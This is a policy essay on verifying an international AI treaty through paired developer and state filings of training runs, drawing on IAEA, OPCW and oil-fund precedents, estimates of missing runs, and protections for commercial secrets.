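How much any of these arrangements helps depends on who is cheating. If the developer in Ohio had deceived its own government, the government would probably want the truth as much as the agency did. It could get a warrant, seize computers and question staff under oath, so the agency would gain a lot from working through the government, whether the developer had reported to the agency directly or through the state. Evaluators inside the company could also help, as long as the company did not remove them first.

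If the government was protecting the developer, it could use the same powers against the agency. Officials could deny the inspectors visas, warn the company of the visit, or delay asking a judge for a warrant. They could also classify the run, which would bar the engineers and any evaluators working beside them from discussing it. Scher and Thiergart design their methods mainly for this harder case, in which a well-resourced state is the violator. MIRI's *Summary* of their work notes that some of the methods would be overkill for domestic companies, which tend to be less willing to break the law.

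When a government controls every entrance, insiders may be the agency's best source of information. The draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would require members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or similar protection. Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

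The agency may not know at first which kind of cheating it faces, but asking the developer and the government for access at the same time could help it find out. If the developer refused and the government obtained a warrant within days, the problem would probably lie with the company. If the developer agreed and the government stopped the visit, other members would have good reason to suspect the government. Both would need a deadline, or the run could finish while they considered the request. Under the draft treaty, a government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself.

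## Whether two sets of filings catch what one misses

If a developer and a state filed conflicting reports on the same training run, the agency would have the reason it needs to ask for a visit. This is the main attraction of dual filing. Even if the agency never got inside, it would know that at least one filing was wrong.

### How to compare two reports

Software first has to work out which reports belong together. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that an American government laboratory built to show how the IAEA might match reports of nuclear shipments. The system considers a shipment report and a receipt report a possible pair only if the batch name, the chemical element and the codes for the two sites agree. It then gives the pair a score, which starts at 1 and falls as the weights, dates and numbers of items diverge. Small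 differences in weight and gaps of up to 60 days between dates do not lower the score. If the score is too low, the pair counts as a partial match until somebody corrects or clarifies a report.

An AI registry could do much the same, but a 60-day allowance would be longer than the entire hypothetical eight-week run. The table shows a possible comparison for that run, with invented tolerances for the dates and chips.

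| Field | Developer's filing | State's filing | Allowed difference | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and data centre | Same names | Same names | None | Match |
| Start date | 1 March | 4 March | 14 days | Match |
| Number of chips | 20,000 | 19,600 | 5% | Match |
| Computation in FLOP | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | A factor of 1.9 | Mismatch |

The factor of 1.9 allows each filer a 30% error, as the European Commission does. This is generous enough that a developer using 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could declare 2.6 × 10²⁵ and still match an accurate state filing. A tighter limit would catch this, but it would also flag many honest estimates.

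To resolve the mismatch, the agency could ask both filers to check their figures, without showing either the other's number. If a government official had entered four weeks instead of eight, for example, the compute provider's bill would show the error, and the official would file a correction. If both filers stood by their numbers, the agency would ask for the logs and then for a visit.

### Nuclear shipments

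When a plant in Canada sends uranium to Japan, both countries report the transfer to the IAEA. The agency receives reports of about 500,000 transfers a year, including those within countries, according to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016). The agency's software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. Staff had to work through the rest by hand.

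Matching records by hand can work. *Transferencias internacionales de materiales nucleares*, an article by Nardi, the head of the IAEA's data-processing section, covers 60,011 records of international shipments of nuclear material from 1982 to 1984. By May 1986 the agency had matched nearly 99% of them, about four in five of those by hand. The 725 left over involved amounts of material far too small for a bomb.

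Most of the problems were clerical. Receivers often didn't know the sender's name for a batch, or used their own. In Nardi's example, the sending country enters the wrong destination code and the receiver uses a different batch name, so nothing connects the two reports until somebody spots the mistake. Some receivers reported late or not at all. Gilligan and colleagues complain that mismatches can stay open for years or even decades and get harder to resolve with time.

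A shared identifier would help match the two sets of filings. Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) note in *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* that countries do not have to report the number on the shipping container, though reporting it would give the software one more field to compare. In an AI registry, the compute provider could put the run's identifier on its bill.

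Under IAEA rules, a country that receives nuclear material must first report the sender's figures, then file a correction if its own measurements differ. This makes the reports easier to match, but a match at that stage shows only that both countries are describing the same shipment. The receiver checks the figures only when it weighs the material. When a developer reports a training run, its government has no material to weigh and may know only what the developer told it. Nuclear shipments are therefore a better precedent for comparing a developer's report with its compute provider's than with its government's, because the developer and the provider each have their own records of the run.

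### Imports and exports of chemicals

The OPCW compares the exports countries declare with the imports their trading partners declare. It records a discrepancy only when the difference exceeds the amount at which a country has to declare the chemical, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3. In an example from the OPCW (2022), one country declares exports of 55 tonnes and the other declares imports of 20, so the OPCW records a discrepancy of 35 tonnes. For a second chemical, the exporter declares 11 tonnes and the importer declares 32. The OPCW records no discrepancy because the difference is 21 tonnes, even though the importer declared nearly three times as much as the exporter.

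Even with this tolerance, most of the larger transfers do not match. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports discrepancies in 581 of the 817 transfers above the threshold in 2019, or 71%. The OPCW (2023) reports discrepancies in 618 of 831 for 2021, or 74%, involving 94 countries.

The agency follows up with the governments, but its report doesn't give the number of discrepancies they explained. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether all 618 were paperwork problems or a few were diversions. In November 2024, officials from 128 countries were still discussing how best to resolve such cases, according to the OPCW (2025).

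Part of the cause was that governments had not agreed on what counted as an import or an export. The members adopted a common definition for their declarations in 2008, as the WTO notes, but that evidently did not solve the problem. The reports are also yearly totals for each chemical and trading partner. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January can be counted in different years, and an official comparing the two totals can't easily tell which cargo caused the gap.

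The record is much better for the most dangerous chemicals, those on Schedule 1. The sending and receiving countries must both notify the OPCW 30 days before each transfer. Countries declared 23 such transfers for 2021, and both sides had given advance notice of 22 of them. In three of those cases, only one side included the transfer in its annual declaration. This is a small sample, and it shows only whether both countries reported, not whether their quantities agreed. Still, large training runs are more like these transfers than like bulk chemicals, because there are few of them and the parties can report each one separately and in advance.

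### Oil companies that never get a bill

The oil-spill compensation fund shows what can go wrong when companies are billed using figures from their governments. Under a 1992 convention, a company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in a year.

Suppose the fund needs £10 million and governments report a billion tonnes of oil. The charge is then a penny a tonne, so a refinery that received five million tonnes owes £50,000. If the refinery's government sends no report, the refinery gets no bill and companies in other countries pay slightly more.

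Some governments have fallen years behind with their reports. A state is liable for any loss this causes the fund. Since 2008 the fund has also delayed paying a government's own spill claims if that government's reports are at least two years late, though fishermen and hotel owners in the country can still collect.

An AI treaty could avoid this gap by requiring developers to file even if their government has not listed them. That would not be enough, because a developer may be reluctant to invite questions, just as a refinery that expects a bill has little reason to report its tonnage. For oil, the port and the tanker's owner also know who took delivery and don't owe the contribution, and compute providers are in a similar position with training runs.

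### Estimating how many runs are missing

Comparing the two lists can also give a rough idea of how many runs are on neither. Suppose developers declare 30 runs in a year, states declare 24, and the agency finds 20 runs on both lists. Ten runs are only on the developers' list and four are only on the states', so the agency knows of 34.

The states declared 20 of the developers' 30 runs, or two-thirds. If they also declared two-thirds of all the runs that took place, their 24 runs must be two-thirds of the total:

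estimated total = developers' runs × states' runs ÷ matching runs = 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36

About two runs are therefore missing from both lists. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are so small. The usual formula for its error gives a range from 34, the number already known, to about 39, so the agency might have missed anywhere from zero to about five runs.

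Bad matching makes the estimate worse. If clerical errors kept the software from matching two of the 20 pairs, the agency would count 18 matches, think it knew of 36 runs and estimate a total of 40. The apparent number of missing runs would double from two to four. Given the record on chemicals, that is a serious weakness, and the agency should check the unmatched entries by hand before it calculates the estimate.

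The larger problem is that the method assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that a run one party leaves out is no more likely than any other to be missing from the other party's list. Suppose there were 46 runs, and states and their developers had agreed to hide ten of them. The agency would still receive lists of 30 and 24 with 20 in common, so it would still estimate 36 and think two runs were missing when twelve were. If the governments copied the developers' list, both lists would contain the same 30 runs, and the agency would estimate 30 and conclude that none were missing.

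A run can be missing from both lists even if the developer and its government haven't colluded. Both can easily overlook a run just above the reporting threshold, and a classified contract may lawfully keep a run off both lists. In each case the estimate comes out too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum.

### A source the government does not control

A better second list would come from someone with no reason to omit the same runs. A foreign compute provider is a good candidate because it has its own billing records and the developer's government can't easily order it to keep quiet.

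Suppose foreign providers report 12 runs, and the agency already knows of nine of them among its 34. This suggests that the agency knows of three-quarters of all runs, and the same calculation gives a total of 34 × 12 ÷ 9, or about 45. The agency would now suspect that 11 runs were missing, which is close to the true number in this example. It could also ask about the three runs that were new to it, which would be more useful than any estimate.

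However, a developer with something to hide would probably avoid foreign data centres and use its own at home. The 12 runs would then come disproportionately from honest developers, and 45 would still be too low. Providers also see a customer's chip use more clearly than its purpose, so some of what they report would turn out not to be training runs.

For a developer with its own data centre, the best outside source may be the chip supplier. A supplier's sales records could show that a company took delivery of 50,000 chips when its filings account for only 20,000, but not how the other 30,000 were used or whether the buyer had resold them. Sales records help less in China if the chips come from a Chinese company, because that supplier answers to the same government as the developer.

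The IAEA compares declarations not only with each other but also with its inspection results, satellite images and trade information, according to *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, credits much of the system's success to these overlapping checks and recommends something similar for AI. One suggestion is that developers or data-centre operators file detailed hardware lists, though Krawec rates this as hard to achieve until an international body has the power to demand them. Baker and colleagues also want several largely independent ways of checking, so that a trick that defeats one does not defeat the others.

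Syria's chemical weapons declaration shows how much physical evidence can add. Syria declared that it had never used one of its production plants to make chemical weapons. The OPCW found traces of a chemical warfare agent in large storage containers there, and in April 2021 it opened a formal inquiry because the government could not adequately explain the traces. According to the OPCW, Syria had amended its original declaration 17 times by the end of 2022, adding another production plant and four research sites. A second filing from the plant's managers would have been no use, because they worked for the same government.

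### What a second filing costs

The extra paperwork is fairly small for a large run, since a compute provider could copy a few lines from its bill. The burden on the agency is a bigger concern. In the example with 34 known runs, 14 are on only one list, and a few officials could follow up on all 14. With a threshold low enough to bring in 1,000 runs, a mismatch rate like the one for chemicals would produce more than 700 inquiries. After closing 300 of those as typing errors, staff might check the rest less carefully.

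The treaty would also have to specify which filing applies during a dispute. The developer's figure might, for example, be below the threshold for a full declaration and the state's above it. The simplest rule is to use the higher figure until the filers agree. A government could then inflate its figure to make trouble for a company it disliked, so the company would need a quick way to present its logs.

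Governments may instead press companies to change their filings to match the state's. An official who sees that the ministry's number differs from the developer's can phone the developer and suggest a correction. The two filings would then match, and the agency would not learn that they had differed. Gilligan and colleagues suggest publishing the number of unmatched nuclear transfers for each country, to shame governments into fixing them. For training runs this could backfire, because the easiest way for a government to lower its number would be to make the company change its filing.

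Sealed filing would make this harder. The agency would wait until it had accepted both reports before showing either one to the other filer or sending the government its copy of the developer's form. It should also keep every earlier version. In the prototype that Frazar and colleagues describe, a corrected entry replaces the old one for matching, but the old one stays on file for auditors. If a developer halved its FLOP figure the day after its government filed a lower one, the agency could ask why. But a government could still dictate the developer's answers before either of them filed, and comparing the two forms would not reveal it.

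## Protecting commercial secrets in an international registry

More people see a developer's plans when there are two filings instead of one. Whether that should worry the developer depends mostly on what the form contains.

Suppose a rival saw the basic filing for the hypothetical run. It would learn that its competitor was training a model with 400 billion parameters on 20,000 chips and would finish in about eight weeks, and it might bring forward its own release. Leaving one number off the form wouldn't hide much, because anyone who has the computation and the parameters can work out the training tokens:

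tokens = computation ÷ (6 × parameters) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 4 × 10¹¹) = 2 × 10¹³

That is 20 trillion tokens, or 50 for every parameter. This ratio would help a competitor decide whether to spend its budget on a bigger model or more data.

Kolt and colleagues would have governments collect far more, including the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), how the developer filters its data, and what it rewards the model for during training. Their cybersecurity items include known vulnerabilities in the developer's software and hardware, and its reasons for using those products anyway. A foreign intelligence service would probably want this security information most, because it could help the service steal the model's weights. The service could use the date when training ends to decide when to try. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as location and computing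 capacity could reveal other strategic information.

Stock traders would be more interested in which chips a developer uses. If a filing showed that a large developer had moved its next run from Nvidia's chips to another supplier's, a reader could trade both companies' shares before the news came out. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which listed American companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Traders made at least $4.1 million using unpublished earnings announcements that the hackers stole.

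### A company's own government or a world agency

The EDGAR theft was from a national government, so a company can't assume its filing is safer with its own government. But an agency with staff from many countries carries an extra risk, since an analyst might pass an American developer's plans to Beijing or a Chinese developer's plans to Washington. It would also hold every large developer's plans in one place, which would make it an attractive target.

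A company's home government is less likely than an international body to help a foreign rival, but it has more ways to use the information against the company. It might regulate the company, buy from its competitors or even own one of them. Some companies would reasonably fear their own government more than a foreign analyst at the international body.

Whether companies or states report affects the risk to commercial secrets less than it might seem to, because the home government sees the full filing if it reports on the developer's behalf, and also if the developer reports directly but must send it a copy. If countries keep their own linked registers, attackers may get in through the least secure one, as they did in the thefts of European carbon allowances.

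How the international agency handles the information could matter more than who reports it. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* says the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the agency to routinely give each member's declarations to all the other members. More than 190 governments may therefore read a chemical company's figures, even if the company has never contacted the OPCW itself.

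Under MIRI's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, the agency would instead keep declared runs confidential unless it decided that one broke the treaty. It would then give every member enough information to judge for itself. For a company worried about foreign governments, filing under this rule could be safer than a state declaration under the chemical treaty's rule, if the agency was secure. But the agency would also receive all the training code, so a single leak there could do much more harm.

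### Rules for agency staff

The OPCW's Confidentiality Annex has the most detailed rules for protecting commercial secrets. The agency may request only the minimum information it needs, and staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. As far as possible, they must store it in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant it concerns. Inspectors may not record things they happen to notice that are unrelated to the treaty. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

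A country must get at least 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to confidential information about activities there, but the company itself gets no notice. The notice would give Washington a chance to object if a Chinese analyst was about to read American filings, though the Annex doesn't give it an explicit veto.

The OPCW grades confidential material as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. According to its *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), officials choose a grade by considering how much damage disclosure could do, including to a commercial firm, and what "selective advantage" it could give somebody else. That test would work well for training runs. A run's start date would be fairly sensitive before the model went on sale and almost worthless afterward, while a new training method might stay valuable for years.

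The IAEA's older inspection rules, in a copy published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), require the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Staff may disclose these secrets only to the director general and to colleagues the director general has authorised to receive them.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act covers the filings that developers already send to the European Commission. It protects trade secrets and source code, and officials may request only strictly necessary data. They must keep the data secure and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with non-EU regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The article doesn't mention an international agency, so the AI Office might need new legal authority before it could forward filings to one. It is too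 early to judge how well the article works because the Commission's enforcement powers are new.

### Who pays for a leak

A company that lost a secret through the OPCW would have little recourse. Under the Annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff. The director general must discipline those responsible and may waive their immunity from prosecution in serious cases, but might prefer to avoid a trial that would embarrass the organisation.

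The Confidentiality Commission of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 20 members and settles confidentiality disputes between member states, or between a state and the OPCW. Companies can't bring a case themselves. Nobody asked the commission to settle a dispute from its creation in 1997 to its meeting in 2016 (OPCW, 2016). In 2024, its members practised conciliation and arbitration on an invented case, according to the *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024). The lack of cases might mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, but it might also mean that governments prefer to complain quietly, or that companies don't find out about leaks or can't persuade their governments to act.

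National and European law give companies more protection. An American federal official who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year and must be dismissed. The EU has to pay for damage its officials cause. Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents about his employer's anticompetitive practices, and the Commission let the company see copies that helped it identify him. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay only half his damages because he had also been careless.

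An AI treaty could copy Euratom's rule on professional secrecy. Euratom's members must treat a breach of secrecy by its staff as an offence against their own secrecy laws, and must prosecute offenders within their jurisdiction if another member or the Commission asks. The AI agency's staff would also have to lose their immunity for deliberate leaks. A compensation fund would help, since an analyst could not repay the value of a stolen training method.

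### Known breaches

The OPCW's best-documented breach involved two of its own inspectors, who had worked on its investigation of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018 and disagreed with its findings. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), one of them gave university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files and exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account. The other kept discussing confidential material with staff after leaving the agency. An assessment by the first inspector later appeared on a website, but investigators couldn't establish who had put it there.

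Both inspectors had left before the investigation began and refused to cooperate with it. The agency's remedies were more training, yearly written confirmations from staff and a review of its rules. The report announced no penalty for either inspector. The case didn't involve a company's secrets, but it suggests that a secrecy agreement does little to restrain someone who has left and strongly believes the agency is wrong.

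Outsiders have also targeted the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped a Russian operation against it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reported that four Russian officers had set up equipment near the agency's offices and were preparing to break into its networks. The host country caught them, so an AI agency's security would depend partly on where it has its headquarters. Russia tried to get more information even though it belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and already receives other members' declarations.

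In 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists, which it had taken from an old server the IAEA no longer used, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) noted that nobody had wiped the server. The scientists had nothing to do with inspections, according to an outside expert quoted in The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. The group later claimed to have confidential information as well. The theft seems to have been embarrassing rather than serious. Still, because hackers can't steal files an agency has already deleted, it is a good argument for the EU's duty to delete data.

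### Keeping the file at the company

Another way to protect secrets is to keep the most sensitive information out of the agency's files. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, a state can keep especially sensitive design information at home if inspectors can examine it there. American nuclear companies can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to send such information to the IAEA, and the commission weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. The OPCW's Annex similarly allows plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant to be kept locked up at the plant.

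A developer could keep its architecture, code and list of data sources in the same way, much as MIRI's draft treats training data. The risk is that the developer might rewrite the file before anyone read it.

A sealed commitment removes most of that risk. As with the military filings described earlier, the agency gets only a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the full record. Suppose the developer's record lists 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The developer adds a long random number to the record and runs the text through a standard hash function, which produces a string of 64 characters. The developer files this string with the agency on 1 March and keeps the record and the random number.

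In September the agency suspects that the run used 40 trillion tokens and challenges the developer to open the record. The developer hands over the text and the random number, and an official runs them through the same function. If all 64 characters of the output match the record, this is the text the developer sealed in March.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a thief who stole the fingerprint could try every plausible record, from 10 billion to 2 trillion parameters in steps of 10 billion, and from 1 to 100 trillion tokens in steps of a trillion. A laptop could test all 20,000 combinations in under a second. With a long enough random number in the text, no computer could try every possibility.

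A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the record was true or complete. The developer could have sealed a false record, although it would have had to commit to it without knowing what evidence the agency might later find. It could also seal two different records and open whichever suited it, so the agency should accept only one fingerprint for each run. If the developer claimed to have lost the file or didn't open it, the treaty would have to treat the record as a false filing. Otherwise, developers could easily avoid reporting by sealing a record and never opening it.

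Sealing each field separately would let the developer reveal the number of tokens without revealing the architecture. The agency would also need a way to replace the hash function, because if researchers broke it, a developer might be able to produce a false record with the right fingerprint. Developers would have to reseal their old records with a new function before the old one was broken.

The drawback of sealed fields is that the agency can't check them until somebody opens them. It couldn't tell if two developers had booked the same chips, or if the parameter and token counts didn't match the declared computation. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, might eventually help. Both sides would inspect a program in advance, the program would run the check on the developer's private data, and the agency would see only the result. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board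 says this is unlikely to be secure against all state-level capabilities, and developers have the most reason to fear attacks by states.

### A form in three parts

A registry could therefore divide the form by how soon the agency needs each fact. The table shows one way to do this for the hypothetical run.

| Part | Contents | Who can read it | When the public sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
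| Notice | Developer, country, start date, range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | The agency and all member states | When the model goes on sale, or after two years if that comes first |
| Checking data | Site, number of chips, end date, parameters, tokens | The agency's checking staff and the home government | Only as national totals |
| Sealed record | Architecture, code, data sources, release plans | The developer, unless the agency challenges it | Never, unless needed to show a breach |

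With a sealed record, the agency would also not hold the fields most likely to cause trouble under export controls. The checking data would still be worth stealing, so the agency should delete it once it is no longer needed for comparisons or disputes.

Kolt and colleagues similarly propose giving governments details of how developers build their models, while giving other developers and outside experts only information about risks, harms and safety measures. Developers that shared no information would receive none. Kolt and colleagues also suggest removing names from reports that might damage a developer's reputation, but concede that readers may still guess who wrote them. Readers would often be able to guess who reported a training run, since so few companies can use 20,000 chips to train one model.

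### The case for publicity

Secrecy also protects the agency from criticism. Under MIRI's rule, members would see the evidence when the agency accused a developer, but not when it cleared one. If its staff missed a false filing or gave in to pressure from a powerful government, no other member could discover this from the agency's files. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could centralise information and power.

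The IAEA has had to protect commercial secrets for decades. According to McIntosh and Burr's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say*, its board decided in 1996 to release most of its documents after two years, but never published the decision and had released very few by 2015. Records of old board meetings were closed to researchers in Vienna, though some were open in the American national archives. McIntosh and Burr accept that inspection files can contain commercial secrets such as reactor designs, but don't think this justifies closing all of them.

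The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes a yearly report with its conclusions about whether countries are keeping their promises. A second part of the report evaluates how well the states and the IAEA's own inspectors performed, but the agency has kept that part from the public (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). One critic recalled seeing an unpublished report on how often surveillance cameras in one country were out of order. Such figures reveal nothing about how to build a reactor, but without them outsiders can't tell how much to trust the conclusions.

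A secret register would also be harder to correct. An engineer, a rival company, or a journalist who has noticed a data centre's electricity bill might know about a large run but couldn't tell that it was missing from the register. The agency could reduce this problem without publishing the register by letting people confidentially report runs they know about and checking those reports against it.

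The agency shouldn't publish everything, because developers would fight the registry or write as little as they could. But it could publish how many filings arrived late, how many pairs of filings didn't match, how many visits governments refused and how long its staff took to resolve each dispute. None of those figures would expose a developer's methods. The treaty should also set a release date for each notice and require the agency to publish the notice automatically on that date, because the IAEA's board had a two-year rule and mostly didn't follow it.
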